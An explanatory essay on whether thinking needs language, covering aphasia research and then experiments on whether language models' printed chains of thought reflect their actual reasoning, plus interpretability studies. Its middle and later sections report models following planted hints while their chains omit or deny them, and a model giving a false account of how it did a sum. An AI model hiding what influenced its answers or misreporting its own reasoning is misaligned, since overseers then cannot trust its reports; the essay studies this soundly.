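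One clear case of this kind can show that an adult doesn't need language for a task. People often lose language and calculation together, but this doesn't show that calculation needs language, because a stroke may damage two neighbouring parts of the brain, one used for each. *Lesion-symptom mapping reveals differential relationships between language and precise versus approximate numeracy* (2025) notes that about 30 per cent of stroke survivors have trouble with numbers, and that the most severe trouble regularly occurs with the most complete loss of language.

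Research on a progressive form of aphasia, in which language fades as the brain degenerates, has produced similar results. *Numerical Cognition in Neurodegenerative Disorders* (2026) reviews a comparison of 14 patients with 28 healthy people. The patients could still recognise numbers fairly well and tell which was larger, but they were much worse at calculating. Their overall number scores were still lower after the researchers adjusted for the patients' language loss, so that loss doesn't seem to be the whole explanation.

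*Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment due to aphasia* emphasizes the connection between language and reasoning. Patients who understood language poorly also did badly at arranging pictures into a story and working out a changing rule for sorting cards. Some could repeat sentences quite well without understanding them but still reasoned badly, so the trouble wasn't just an inability to rehearse words. This suggests that understanding language may help with these tasks. But damage to neighbouring brain areas could also explain the correlations, and patients in other studies who did better show that at least some reasoning survives without language.

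Language may help with one part of a task and not the rest. *The componential nature of arithmetical cognition* mentions a patient with aphasia who was very bad at recalling arithmetical facts but excellent at working out answers from other facts. If the carpenter were like this patient, he might forget that seven and eight make fifteen, but work it out by adding one to the sum of seven and seven.

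People with aphasia may still talk to themselves silently. In the pilot study in *Inner speech in the daily lives of people with aphasia*, most participants reported frequent inner speech, and one sometimes saw words as if on a teleprompter. So a patient's silence doesn't prove that she has no words in her head. The most convincing cases of thinking without words are people who also can't understand sentences, since inner sentences would presumably be of little use to them.

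### Quiet language areas

A stroke often damages both the language areas of the brain and other areas very close to them, a problem researchers can avoid by scanning healthy people. Fedorenko and colleagues first find each person's language areas, for instance by seeing which areas respond more to sentences than to strings of nonsense words, and then give the same person other tasks. The language areas respond little when people do arithmetic, follow logical arguments, read computer code or consider what someone else is thinking. Other areas do respond, and some of them are right beside the language areas, which helps explain why a stroke so often damages both.

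A scan shows which brain areas are active during a task but not, by itself, which ones the task requires. The argument is strong because it combines scans with the aphasia cases. Fedorenko and colleagues also note that good language doesn't guarantee good reasoning. People with Williams syndrome, a genetic disorder, can have almost typical language despite an intellectual disability. The researchers accept that someone may yet find a kind of thinking that uses the language areas and that people with aphasia can't do, but they know of none.

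Fedorenko and colleagues also argue that language is well suited to communication. In 37 languages, words that belong together in a sentence tend to be closer together than they would be in a random order, which makes sentences easier to say and follow. The linguist Noam Chomsky had argued that ambiguous words show language isn't mainly for communication. Fedorenko's team replies that listeners can usually tell which meaning is intended, so we can save effort by reusing short words. They add that our thoughts don't seem ambiguous, which would be odd if we thought in language.

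This is a good argument about what has shaped languages, but it gives us less reason to deny that people think in them. Telephones are designed for talking to other people, but people also use them as torches. Watumull goes much further in *Language Is a "Quite Useless" Tool*, a reply to the paper. He argues that language isn't *for* anything, and that it creates thoughts, primarily for communicating with ourselves. A follower of Chomsky could also say that a stroke removes a person's ability to use language but leaves an inner grammar with which she still thinks. Fedorenko and colleagues answer that the areas they study handle speech, writing and sign, and are used both to understand and to produce sentences, so these areas seem to be where such abstract knowledge is. Anyone who proposes another inner grammar elsewhere needs to say how we could detect it.

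### Did language help to build reasoning?

Varley's three men had learned arithmetic long before they lost their language. Perhaps a child needs words to acquire an ability that an adult can use without them. Some experiments support this. When researchers called a large object "daddy" and a small one "baby", children could solve problems about relative size that they otherwise found difficult. Other researchers trained children on sentences that report what someone thinks, and the children then understood false beliefs better.

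Fedorenko and colleagues doubt that language is necessary even at this stage. Brain scans suggest that the language areas are already separate from those for reasoning in young children. Some deaf children also grow up for years with little or no language, because they can't hear speech and nobody around them signs. They can still learn mathematics and work out chains of causes, though some of their reasoning develops late. These delays suggest that language is a great help, if only because other people use it to tell us things, but it can be a great help without being necessary. The rhyming experiment shows that words may also help adults do better at a task they can already do.

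### What counts as thinking?

Some patients who lose their language still reason much as before, as Fodor's theory predicts. This supports Mentalese only modestly, because patients who reason without English may not be using sentences of another kind either. Vygotsky might be surprised by how much abstract reasoning can survive. Fedorenko and colleagues take the aphasia cases as evidence against Carruthers's suggestion that language combines information from different parts of the mind. Carruthers's 1996 view that some *conscious* thinking is inner speech is harder to test, because we can't learn from a patient's answers to sums what has changed in her experience.

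The experiments also rely on different ideas of thinking. Fedorenko and colleagues count both knowledge of the world and reasoning with it as thinking, so a patient who works out that 654 comes next has been thinking, whatever her experience was like. Hurlburt looks for an experience of having a definite thought. The woman wondering about the pickup truck had one, though she didn't solve anything. More experiments of both kinds could show whether people need words or images for either of these, but not which one counts as thinking.

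A brain scan might well distinguish the carpenter from the actor, if the areas that respond to arithmetic were active only in the carpenter. But researchers found those areas by giving people sums and seeing which parts responded, so they had to know what counts as doing a sum before they could look for it in the brain.

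## Does a language model's answer depend on the reasoning it prints?

A language model's chain of thought is only text, so a researcher can easily cut it short, plant a mistake in it or replace it with a row of dots, and then see whether the model's answer changes. Nobody can do the same with the carpenter, changing "fifteen" to "sixteen" in his head halfway through his sum to see what length of plank he buys.

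### Three cups and eight swaps

Suppose that a ball is under the left-hand cup of three, and somebody swaps two of the cups eight times. We describe the swaps to a language model and ask where the ball ends up. The model could write down the position after each swap:

| Swap | Cups that change places | Where the ball is now |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | left and middle | middle |
| 2 | middle and right | right |
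| 3 | left and middle | right |
| 4 | left and right | left |
| 5 | middle and right | left |
| 6 | left and middle | middle |
| 7 | left and right | middle |
| 8 | middle and right | right |

To write the fourth line, the network needs only two facts: the ball was on the right after the third swap, and the fourth swap exchanges left and right. The first is in the text it has already written, and the second is in the question. The network produces each token in one pass through a fixed number of layers, but it then adds that token to its input, so later passes can start from finished results. The text serves as working memory, like paper used for long division.

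When we ask for the answer straight away, the network has to process all eight swaps before it prints its first word. If it followed the ball one swap at a time, it would need enough layers for eight steps in a row, and for a few hundred swaps it probably wouldn't have enough.

But a network could solve the problem in fewer steps by combining swaps. The first two swaps together move a ball from left to right, from middle to left, and from right to middle. We can work this out without knowing where the ball is, so the network could combine all four pairs of swaps at the same time. It could then combine the four results into two, and the two into one. That takes three rounds instead of eight, and a thousand swaps would take only ten. A large network may well be able to solve the cup problem in a single pass, using a method that the eight lines in the table don't show.

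Other problems seem to have no such shortcut. For example, we might square a number, divide the result by some large number, square the remainder, and so on. As far as anyone knows, we have to finish each step before starting the next.

*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) explains mathematically the difference that written steps make. Without them, the number of layers in a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, limits how many computations it can do one after another. With *T* written steps, that number rises to *T*. So transformers with enough steps can solve problems that they otherwise couldn't, assuming some conjectures that most computer scientists believe but nobody has proved.

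The number of written steps matters too. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) considers how that number grows with the length of the problem. If doubling the length adds only one step, the steps don't help much. On the same kind of assumption, a transformer still couldn't always tell whether a driver can get from one place to another on a map of one-way streets. If the number of steps grows in proportion to the length, the transformer can solve more problems of the step-by-step kind.

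These results are about what some transformer could do with the right settings. They don't show that training will find those settings, or that anyone could read the steps. A model that wrote "X7" in place of "right" would have just as good a working memory.

### Memory, report or extra time

The eight lines about the cups might help the model in more than one way, or not at all. If the model uses them as working memory, changing a line should change what comes after it. For example, if we change the third position from "right" to "left", a model that relies on its text should finish with the ball in the middle.

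We might also read the lines as a report of how the model got its answer. If the network had instead combined the swaps in pairs, without using the lines, that report would be wrong even though every line described the ball correctly.

The printed reasoning might instead help only through extra computing time. Each additional token gives the network another pass through its layers, whatever the token is. If that is the only benefit, a row of dots might work as well.

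Researchers call a chain faithful when it reflects what the model relied on to reach its answer. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) distinguishes faithfulness from validity. If the model wrote the wrong position on the third line and then used it, the chain would be faithful but invalid.

### Cutting the chain short

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran the first large set of experiments on whether a model's answer depends on its printed reasoning. They used a model from the AI company Anthropic and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. The model's chains of reasoning averaged about four sentences. The researchers cut each chain off after each sentence in turn and asked the model to answer immediately.

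Having the chain changed the model's answer more than 60 per cent of the time on algebra word problems, but less than 10 per cent of the time on three sets of school science questions. The model got 96 per cent of the easiest science questions right without a chain, so it rarely needed one.

They also planted mistakes in the model's reasoning. In one question, 30 per cent of the people in an imaginary group own a television, and 24 per cent of those owners have at least four. The model had to work out what percentage of the whole group has at least four. It multiplied correctly and chose 7.2 per cent. The researchers then changed 24 to 20 in its working. The model carried on from there and got 6 per cent, which wasn't one of the choices. It then chose 4.67 per cent, although 7.2 was slightly closer. The 6 per cent is hard to explain unless the model was using the number in its text.

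When the answer doesn't change, it is less clear what to conclude. A woman who remembers that seven eights are fifty-six may add up the eights on paper because her teacher wants to see some working. If we tore up the page, she would still say fifty-six. Her working is correct, but she didn't need it, and her teacher can't tell from it that she remembered the answer. Many of the chains of reasoning about school science may have been like this.

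A chain can also affect the answer without making it much more accurate. On a set of logic questions, cutting the chain short changed the model's answers more often than on any other set except algebra, but the full chain raised accuracy only from 42 to 43 per cent.

Lanham and colleagues found that on most of the tasks they tested, larger and more capable models relied less on their chains of thought. This makes sense if a bigger network can do more in one pass. So we can't use an experiment on an old model to infer how much a new one depends on its chain for the same question. We would expect the newer model to need its chain only for harder questions.

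In all such experiments, an edit may change the answer merely by disturbing the model. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) describes a way to check for this. The experimenters change one intermediate value in a problem, calculate which answer should now follow, and see whether the model gives it. They also make an edit that should leave the answer unchanged. In the television example, the model informally passed part of such a test, because it worked out the 6 per cent that the planted mistake led to, even though it couldn't choose that answer.

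### Hints that go unmentioned

A chain might be good working memory and still leave out something important. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues added text to their prompts that suggested a particular answer. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) reports that the added text shifted the models' answers a good deal, but that the chains didn't mention it. Later researchers found cases where a model followed a hint but wrote in its chain that it had not seen one.

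Unlike Turpin, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They put six kinds of hint into multiple-choice questions and looked at the cases where the hint changed the answer. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), Claude's printed reasoning acknowledged the hint in only 25 per cent of these cases, and DeepSeek's in 39 per cent.

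Young then ran a similar experiment on twelve reasoning models that anyone can download. He asked each model 498 questions without a hint and again with each of six hints, all pointing to a wrong answer. One hint was that a Stanford professor favoured the answer, and another was that somebody had got it by breaking into the answer key. In 10,276 cases the model switched to the hinted answer. Young used another model, Claude Sonnet 4, to judge whether the chain had acknowledged the hint. He also tried searching for telltale phrases and then having three other models vote.

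| Model | Hint acknowledged, by Claude Sonnet 4's judgement | Hint acknowledged, by the second method |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 90% | 98% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85% | 95% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 81% | 72% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 75% | 96% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 75% | 95% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 73% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68% | 99% |
| ERNIE-4.5-21B | 63% | 75% |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B | 61% | 67% |
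| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 57% | 80% |
| QwQ-32B | 56% | 67% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 40% | 37% |

These figures are much higher than Chen's. For DeepSeek-R1, which was in both experiments, Chen's figure was 39 per cent and Young's was 75 per cent. Young thinks this is probably because his hints were blunter, his judge counted more things as an acknowledgement, and the model may have changed between the experiments. The table's two columns also differ, by about 30 percentage points for Qwen3.5-27B, so we shouldn't treat any of these numbers as a fixed fact about a model. But by either method every model sometimes followed a hint without mentioning it, and Young found no strong connection between a model's size and how often it acknowledged the hints.

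How often the chains acknowledged a hint depended heavily on the kind of hint. Claude Sonnet 4 judged that they acknowledged the stolen answer key 79 per cent of the time and the Stanford professor 54 per cent. The lowest figure was 36 per cent, for a hint that the model had chosen the same answer in an earlier conversation. This makes it harder to use chains to find out whether a model is just agreeing with people.

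Young also searched the chains and the final answers separately for words connected with the hint. About 87 per cent of the chains contained them, but only 29 per cent of the final answers did. For GPT-OSS-120B the figures were 93 per cent and zero. He suggests that the models recognise the hint's influence and then suppress it. However, his prompts told the models to select exactly one answer, which may have led them to leave out any explanation. Either way, a user who sees only the final answer will usually learn nothing about the hint.

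### Leaving out the professor

A woman who says she picked a restaurant for its menu and prices may leave out that a friend mentioned it first. Her explanation is incomplete, but the menu may still have been one of her reasons. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) think in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that many chains of thought are like her explanation, and that researchers have been too quick to call them unfaithful.

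Their best evidence comes from giving a model a chain that it wrote for a slightly different prompt. They did it roughly like this:

1. The model answers a question without any hint, and the researchers keep its chain.
2. They ask the question again, adding that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B. The model writes a new chain that leads to B but doesn't mention the professor.
3. They remove the sentence about the professor and give the model the original question with the second chain.
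4. They check whether the model now gives B a higher probability than it did with the first chain.

The third step removes the professor from the prompt, so any remaining effect must come through the chain. With three small models, B became more likely on every set of questions. The researchers also tried the reverse, keeping the professor in the prompt but using the chain from before he was added. This usually made B more likely too, so the hint influenced the answer both through the chain and directly from the prompt.

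A chain like the second one fails as a report, since a reader would never learn about the professor from it. But it still helps the model get to B, so a chain can be misleading and still affect the answer.

The pattern didn't hold everywhere. When a line of computer code in the prompt gave the answer, most of the hint's effect on the model's answer did not pass through the chain, and with one larger reasoning model the chain made the hinted answer less likely. Zaman and Srivastava used a program to detect mentions of the hint, and it found only 31 per cent of those that people found by hand. But they got similar results when they repeated two other tests using only chains that contained no hint words.

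They also argue that a model will often mention the professor at least once over many attempts. With sixteen chains for the same question, one model had nearly a 90 per cent chance of doing so. A 13 per cent chance in each chain would be enough to produce that figure, and somebody who read only one chain would then usually see no mention of him. The result shows that the model can produce a fuller report, but it doesn't give us reason to expect one from a single chain.

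Developers may be able to make a model's answer depend more on the reasoning it prints. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes training methods that discourage a model from taking a shortcut from the prompt to the answer. After this training, the models' printed reasoning revealed more of the shortcuts they still took.

### Dots instead of words

Lanham and colleagues also replaced whole chains of reasoning with rows of dots. The dots didn't help, and on some questions they made the model's answers slightly worse. If the chains had helped only by giving the network extra time, the dots should have helped too. Rewording the chains made little difference, which suggests that the benefit didn't come from a code hidden in the phrasing. In 2023, then, the meaning of the words seemed to matter.

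But later researchers did get dots to work. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) recounts that Jacob Pfau and colleagues trained small transformers in 2024 to solve problems using dots alone, though only with examples designed to teach this. *Thinking Without Words* (2026) mentions similar work with special "pause" tokens. Ryan Greenblatt then found that some of the largest models could use meaningless text without such training. When he put 300 numbers, counting upwards, before the answer to a three-part question, Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy rose from 18 to 34 per cent.

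Brauer and colleagues found the same effect in two models that anyone can download. They asked, for example, for Mozart's age at death plus 93. DeepSeek V3 got 54 per cent of such questions right when it had to answer immediately, and about 72 per cent with a hundred or more dots. Its score on short chains of equations rose from 31 to 61 per cent, but its score on adding two remembered facts rose only from 21 to 24 per cent. Counting or reciting the alphabet helped about as much as dots, while the same numbers or letters jumbled helped less. Dots placed before the question had no effect.

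We can explain this without supposing that the dots have a secret meaning. The network runs through all its layers at each dot and can use what it computed at earlier dots, so it has more room to work on several parts of a problem in parallel. Brauer and colleagues even recovered many of the intermediate results from the activations. But the printed dot is the same whatever the network has just computed. If the model prints "right", the next pass can begin from that result, but if it prints a dot, the result stays partway up the layers and any step that builds on it has to happen in a higher layer.

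So dots can provide extra computing time, but they can't replace written results in a problem that needs many steps in a row. They could help a network combine the cup swaps in pairs, but they shouldn't help much with squaring a number a thousand times. Researchers have mostly found the benefit in problems with only a few steps, which also fits this explanation.

A shopkeeper may whistle while she adds up a bill in her head, but the whistling isn't her sum. A row of dots printed by a language model seems much the same, except that the model does worse without it.

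### Someone else's working

In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) used text that, unlike the dots, looks like reasoning but belongs to a different problem.

Researchers trained small transformers to find routes through mazes. Each training example had a maze, a record of how a standard search program had explored it, and a correct route. The record listed each square the program had considered and its distance from the start, so another program could check every step of any record a transformer wrote. In a second set of examples, they shuffled the records so that each maze came with the record for a different maze.

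A transformer trained only on mazes and routes solved 10 per cent of new mazes. One also trained on the correct records solved 80 per cent, and one trained on the shuffled records solved 83 per cent. On a different type of maze, training with the shuffled records led to 89 per cent solved, compared with 56 per cent for the correct records. The transformers trained on shuffled records never wrote a valid record. They wrote a search of some other maze, then usually gave a correct route through the maze they were given.

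Ryle's actor can recite a page of long division without dividing. These transformers are more like a schoolboy who copies his neighbour's working for a different question and still answers his own correctly. They must work out their answers somehow, but we wouldn't say that they do so in the text they print.

The researchers then rewarded correct routes, as developers do with reasoning models. The accuracy of the transformer with shuffled training rose from 83 to over 99 per cent, but its records were still never valid. More worryingly, in a transformer that had learned from correct records, the rewards raised accuracy from 56 to 89 per cent but reduced the share of correct routes that came with a valid record from 81 to 43 per cent.

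Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, tried shuffled working again on artificial arithmetic problems, and this time it didn't help. Two of them had also worked on the mazes. Each problem had several quantities that depended on one another, so the transformer had to calculate them in a suitable order. They trained it on problems with up to 15 operations, then tested it on longer ones. A transformer that always answered zero would have got about 15 per cent right.

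| Working in the training examples | Correct, up to 15 operations | Correct, exactly 15 operations | Correct, 20 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct working | 100.0% | 98.8% | 83.3% |
| First tenth of the sentences jumbled | 99.9% | 98.5% | 83.9% |
| First three tenths of the sentences jumbled | 98.6% | 74.9% | 43.5% |
| Working from another problem | 81.7% | 19.9% | 16.5% |
| No working | 87.6% | 24.7% | 18.0% |

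Here the transformer did slightly worse with another problem's working than with none, and far better with correct working than with either. So the maze experiment doesn't show that the content of a chain never matters. The difference may be because a network can search much of a maze in parallel, so irrelevant text helps by giving it more room to compute, whereas long arithmetic needs written intermediate results. This is a guess, but it fits the formal results about written steps.

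Puduppully and colleagues correctly stress that the transformers in the rows for jumbled text never wrote valid working. These transformers learned to begin with a jumble, and the researchers' checking program rejects the whole chain if any part of it doesn't make sense. But the jumble still contained the right names and numbers, and the sentences after it were normal, so the rest of the chain could still have been useful.

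Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, looked at what bad examples do to a model that later gets rewards for correct answers. They gave a small language model school mathematics problems with mistakes in the working. When every example contained a mistake, its accuracy was 14 per cent, against 44 per cent with correct examples. After the rewards, both versions scored about 60 per cent. A version that had first seen just eight false sums, such as one giving 26 as the sum of 655 and 115, reached 69 per cent. A version with no examples at all reached only 35. (The researchers counted a problem as solved if either of two attempts was right.)

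They conclude that the examples taught the model how to lay out its working, and that it learned to reason from the rewards. In the maze experiment, the working stayed irrelevant throughout the extra training, whereas Misra's model could replace its bad working with something more useful. The eight false sums may have helped only by getting the model to write some steps before its answer.

### Right answers from wrong working

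A transformer trained only on correct working can still print a wrong step and get the right answer. One of Puduppully's problems is about the number of organs in a salt marsh full of manatees. To find the number of organs in each manatee, the transformer has to add two kinds of organ, and there are 21 of one kind. The marsh also has 21 manatees, so if the transformer adds the number of manatees by mistake, it still gets the right total.

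Mistakes like this were rare on familiar problems. With 15 operations, only 0.5 per cent of the correct answers came with invalid working, but with 23 operations, 31.6 per cent did. In about half of those cases the grammar and arithmetic were correct, so a reader would have had to compare the working with the problem to notice the mistake.

These transformers were tiny and were trained only on this one kind of problem, so we can't infer much about the largest models from the percentages. Puduppully and colleagues give a good reason to test those models on unfamiliar problems, because chains that are reliable on easy questions may not be reliable on hard ones. People already depend on such chains for serious purposes. In August 2026, investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, read the chains of a large group of OpenAI's agents and reported that one chain contained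 reasoning about whether the agent should give up its own success to benefit the group. Nobody has a program that can check every line of a chain like that, as a program can for the chains about the manatees.

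## Is the real thinking hidden inside the model?

If a transformer prints a search of one maze and then gives the correct route through another, it must have found that route in its activations, because the printed search was of a different maze. Engineers can record every activation, whereas neurologists can't record all the activity in a human brain. But nobody can read a sum or a plan directly from millions of unlabelled numbers, so researchers have had to invent ways of interpreting them.

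### From Dallas to Austin

A single unit in a network often takes part in several unrelated jobs, so it is hard to say what any one unit represents. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) addressed this by building a second network that imitates the first but has units with clearer jobs. They studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from Anthropic, where they worked. The second network has 30 million of these units, called features, and only a small share are active at once. The researchers label a feature, for example as "Texas", by looking at the passages where it is active. They then diagram which features made others more active leading up to a particular word.

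For example, the model completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might get there in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin, or it might have memorised a similar sentence. In the diagram, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, which combine with "capital" features to produce "Austin". There is also a shortcut that skips Texas, so both explanations are partly right.

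The diagram describes only the imitation, so the researchers also tested it on the original model. They replaced the activity for Texas with the activity for California, taken from a question about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". This result is hard to explain if the model was only reciting a sentence about Dallas.

Lindsey and colleagues say their diagrams gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published the successes. Their method also takes for granted how the network moves information from one word to another. So their cases show what can happen inside a model, but not how often.

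### Thirty-six and fifty-nine

A child working out 36 + 59 at school adds the 6 and the 9, writes down 5, carries 1, and then adds the tens. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku instead uses two paths at the same time.

One path makes a rough estimate, adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 to get a sum near 92. (The labels are approximate, so these numbers don't quite add up.) The other path finds only the last digit. It adds a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 and gets a number ending in 5, using a table of one-digit sums that the model has memorised, as most people have. The number ending in 5 closest to 92 is 95, so the two paths together give the right answer.

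The researchers then asked the model for the sum in one word, and then asked how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. But their diagram for this conversation contained the same features as before. They attribute the mismatch to how the model was trained. It learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, and it learned to do sums because training adjusted its settings until the answers came out right, and neither process would make the explanation match the method.

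The model gave this explanation after its answer, so it can't have used the explanation as working memory. If it had written the schoolbook steps first, it might well have relied on them, just as a model tracking a ball under cups can rely on the positions it has written down. The case shows that a model can be wrong about how it got an answer, but it is much weaker evidence about working written before the answer.

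The explanation is still useful, because someone who asks how we got 95 may want to know whether to believe it, and the schoolbook method gives her a good reason to. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ryle compared applying a standard to make sure of a performance with showing a ticket to secure the right to travel by rail. The ticket entitles the passenger to her journey, but it would be a category mistake to list it with the pistons and levers that move the train. Similarly, "carry the 1" justifies the answer 95. The problem is that the model wrote that it *had* carried the 1, which is a claim about how it produced the answer.

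The feature for adding a 6 and a 9 is also active in text that has no plus sign. In one list of references, it helped the model predict the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal began in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 plus 36, or 1995. When the researchers swapped in the feature for adding a 9 and a 9, the model predicted 1998. This is good evidence that the model uses the feature to add a 6 and a 9, even when it isn't answering a question about arithmetic.

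### Writing towards a rabbit

Lindsey and colleagues also asked the model for a rhyming couplet. The first line was "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the second was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, which suggests that the model looked for a rhyme before it wrote the second line, even though it produces one token at a time.

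When the researchers suppressed "rabbit" at that point, the model wrote a line that led to "habit" instead. They also planted either "rabbit" or "green" in 25 other poems, and the model ended its line with the planted word 70 per cent of the time. It often changed the rest of the line to fit it. For example, a line about the moon "Illuminating the peaceful night" became "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit". In the carrot poem, changes like this had an effect only when the researchers made them at the line break.

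The researchers found planned words in only about half of the poems they looked at. The model may have improvised the others, or the method may have missed the plan. Even so, the planned rhyme seems a better case for hidden thinking than the sum. A reader who had only the couplet couldn't tell whether the model had planned "rabbit" or hit on it by luck. The plan also affected the words leading up to the last one.

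### Steps that never reach the page

The rabbit plan needed only a few steps. A long calculation is harder to keep inside the network, so written steps help. But each pass outputs only one token, and the network has to recover everything else about the result from earlier activations.

In 2024 Shibo Hao and colleagues tried to get round this with a system called Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought". Coconut skips the token and starts the next pass from the final activations. Hao's team trained it on problems with written working, then gradually replaced the written steps with unprinted ones. Activations can keep open several possible steps where a token would commit the model to one, which helped with problems that required a search. Coconut did worse than written working on school mathematics.

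A 2025 model by Jonas Geiping and colleagues instead runs the same block of layers several times before it produces each token, so it can do more computation without writing more text.

These systems are a problem for the view that a model's thinking just is its chain of thought. On that view, Coconut thought less and less as Hao's team replaced more of the written steps, even when it went on solving the same problems. Ryle's architect is a similar problem for the view that people think in words, but anyone could watch him try out one arrangement of his toy bricks after another, whereas with Coconut we have only the answer and some numbers.

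### Words the model is ready to say

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), also at Anthropic, looked for activity inside a model that makes it ready to say a particular word. Their tool, which they call the Jacobian lens, answers a question about each layer of the network: if we changed the activations here slightly, how would the final activations change, at this word or any later one? They worked this out for a thousand texts and took the average:

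*J* = average of ∂*h*(final layer, word *t*′) / ∂*h*(this layer, word *t*), for every *t*′ from *t* onwards

Here *h* stands for the activations, and the fraction is the rate at which one set of them changes with the other. A pattern of activity might happen to lead to the word "spider" in one text, but the researchers wanted the patterns that would make the model likely to output "spider" in most texts, so they averaged the rate across texts. *J*, combined with the model's usual way of turning final activations into words, gives a ranked list of words for any point in the network.

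The list often included words that the model never printed. When they asked a model to concentrate on citrus fruits while it copied out a sentence about a painting, "orange" came to the top of the list. When they gave another model the problem (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the numbers 21, 42 and 49 reached the top in successive layers.

The researchers then tried changing the words. When the model is asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, it answers 8, and the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers. When they replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer became 6. Across 50 questions of this kind, the swap produced the answer that fit the new word 54 per cent of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent of the time in two larger models.

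To test whether any activity connected with spiders would have worked as well, the researchers split the activity for each unspoken idea into the part the lens picks out and everything else. The lens's part accounted for only about 10 to 15 per cent of the activity's variance, but swapping it gave the matching answer to 61 per cent of 90 questions. Swapping everything else gave the matching answer to 28 per cent, which fell to 6 per cent when the researchers held the lens's part fixed.

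Their most interesting experiment used short passages of prose in a recognisable language. With a Spanish passage, they replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with the pattern for "French" while the model read the question:

| Task | Answer before the swap | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language of the passage | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
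| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage changes language, after the researchers insert a French sentence | Yes | Yes |

Across eight passages, the swap changed nearly every answer that involved naming the language or working something out from it. It had almost no effect on continuing the text or noticing the foreign sentence.

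The researchers also suppressed the ten strongest patterns at every word. In the most severe version of this test, the model could answer hardly any questions like the one about the spider, but it could still classify reviews as favourable or not and pick the odd one out of a list. On school mathematics problems, its performance fell much less if it could write out its working. Gurnee and colleagues think writing out the working replaced something the model would otherwise have had to do internally, which supports the view that written steps can serve as working memory.

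### A global workspace

The study's title refers to a theory that specialised processes do most of the brain's work separately, and that we become conscious of information when it enters a shared "workspace" that many of them can use. Gurnee and colleagues claim that language models have something that works similarly. A model can report, hold on to and reason with a small set of its representations, while most of its processing goes on without them.

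They take no position on whether the model has experiences, and they don't claim that it has all the machinery the theory attributes to the brain, where signals keep passing back and forth between areas. They recommend the lens for catching a model that is planning something harmful, but they don't think it would always work, because a well-practised habit might not use the workspace.

*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) contains outside opinions that Anthropic invited. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists who helped to develop global workspace theory, think that becoming conscious of something is its entry into the workspace, "nothing more, nothing less". They call the study a landmark but warn against pressing the comparison with people too far, because the model has no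 body and no lasting memory of events. They also point out that people often invent accounts of their own mental processes, much as Claude did when it said it had carried the 1. The third part, by Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, includes a replication of some of the findings on a model that anyone can download. This is reassuring because the evidence otherwise comes mainly from the company that makes the models.

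Hugging Face's *J-Space*, a guide for general readers, seems right to conclude that the study doesn't show whether Claude has experiences.

### In English again

Williams and Ryle disagreed about whether it makes sense to say that somebody thinks in English, and researchers have begun to ask the same question about models. When Gurnee and colleagues asked a model in Chinese for the opposite of "small", the lens showed the English word "big" in the middle layers. They swapped the English patterns for "big" and "bigger" with those for "long" and "longer", and the model answered with the Chinese word for "long". They suggest that the model in some sense "thinks in English".

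That may be reading too much into the lens, which can describe activity only by listing tokens. The lens could return "big" even if the model's idea of bigness belonged to no language, if that idea led more readily to an English word than to a Chinese one. Lindsey and colleagues found roughly this in the older model. Most of the features that handled the opposite of "small" were active whether the question was in English, French or Chinese, but they connected more directly to English answers.

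Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge a wider version of this problem. The workspace they describe consists of words, but a tool built from words would probably miss anything else. They also suggest that words might really be special in these models because a language model can act only by producing them. If so, they predict, a model that can also make pictures might develop a visual part of its workspace.

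### A quieter procession

Gurnee and colleagues describe the contents of the workspace as "a small, evolving set of unspoken words". Anyone who concludes that these words are the model's thinking has returned to the procession view, with the procession now inside the model.

Ryle objected that the same words can occur without the thinking, as when an actor recites a sum. Similarly, the word "Spanish" appeared on the lens about equally often in all the tasks with the Spanish passages, but it affected only some of them. So a list of the unspoken words would not show what the model was doing with them. The researchers found out by changing a word and seeing what else changed.

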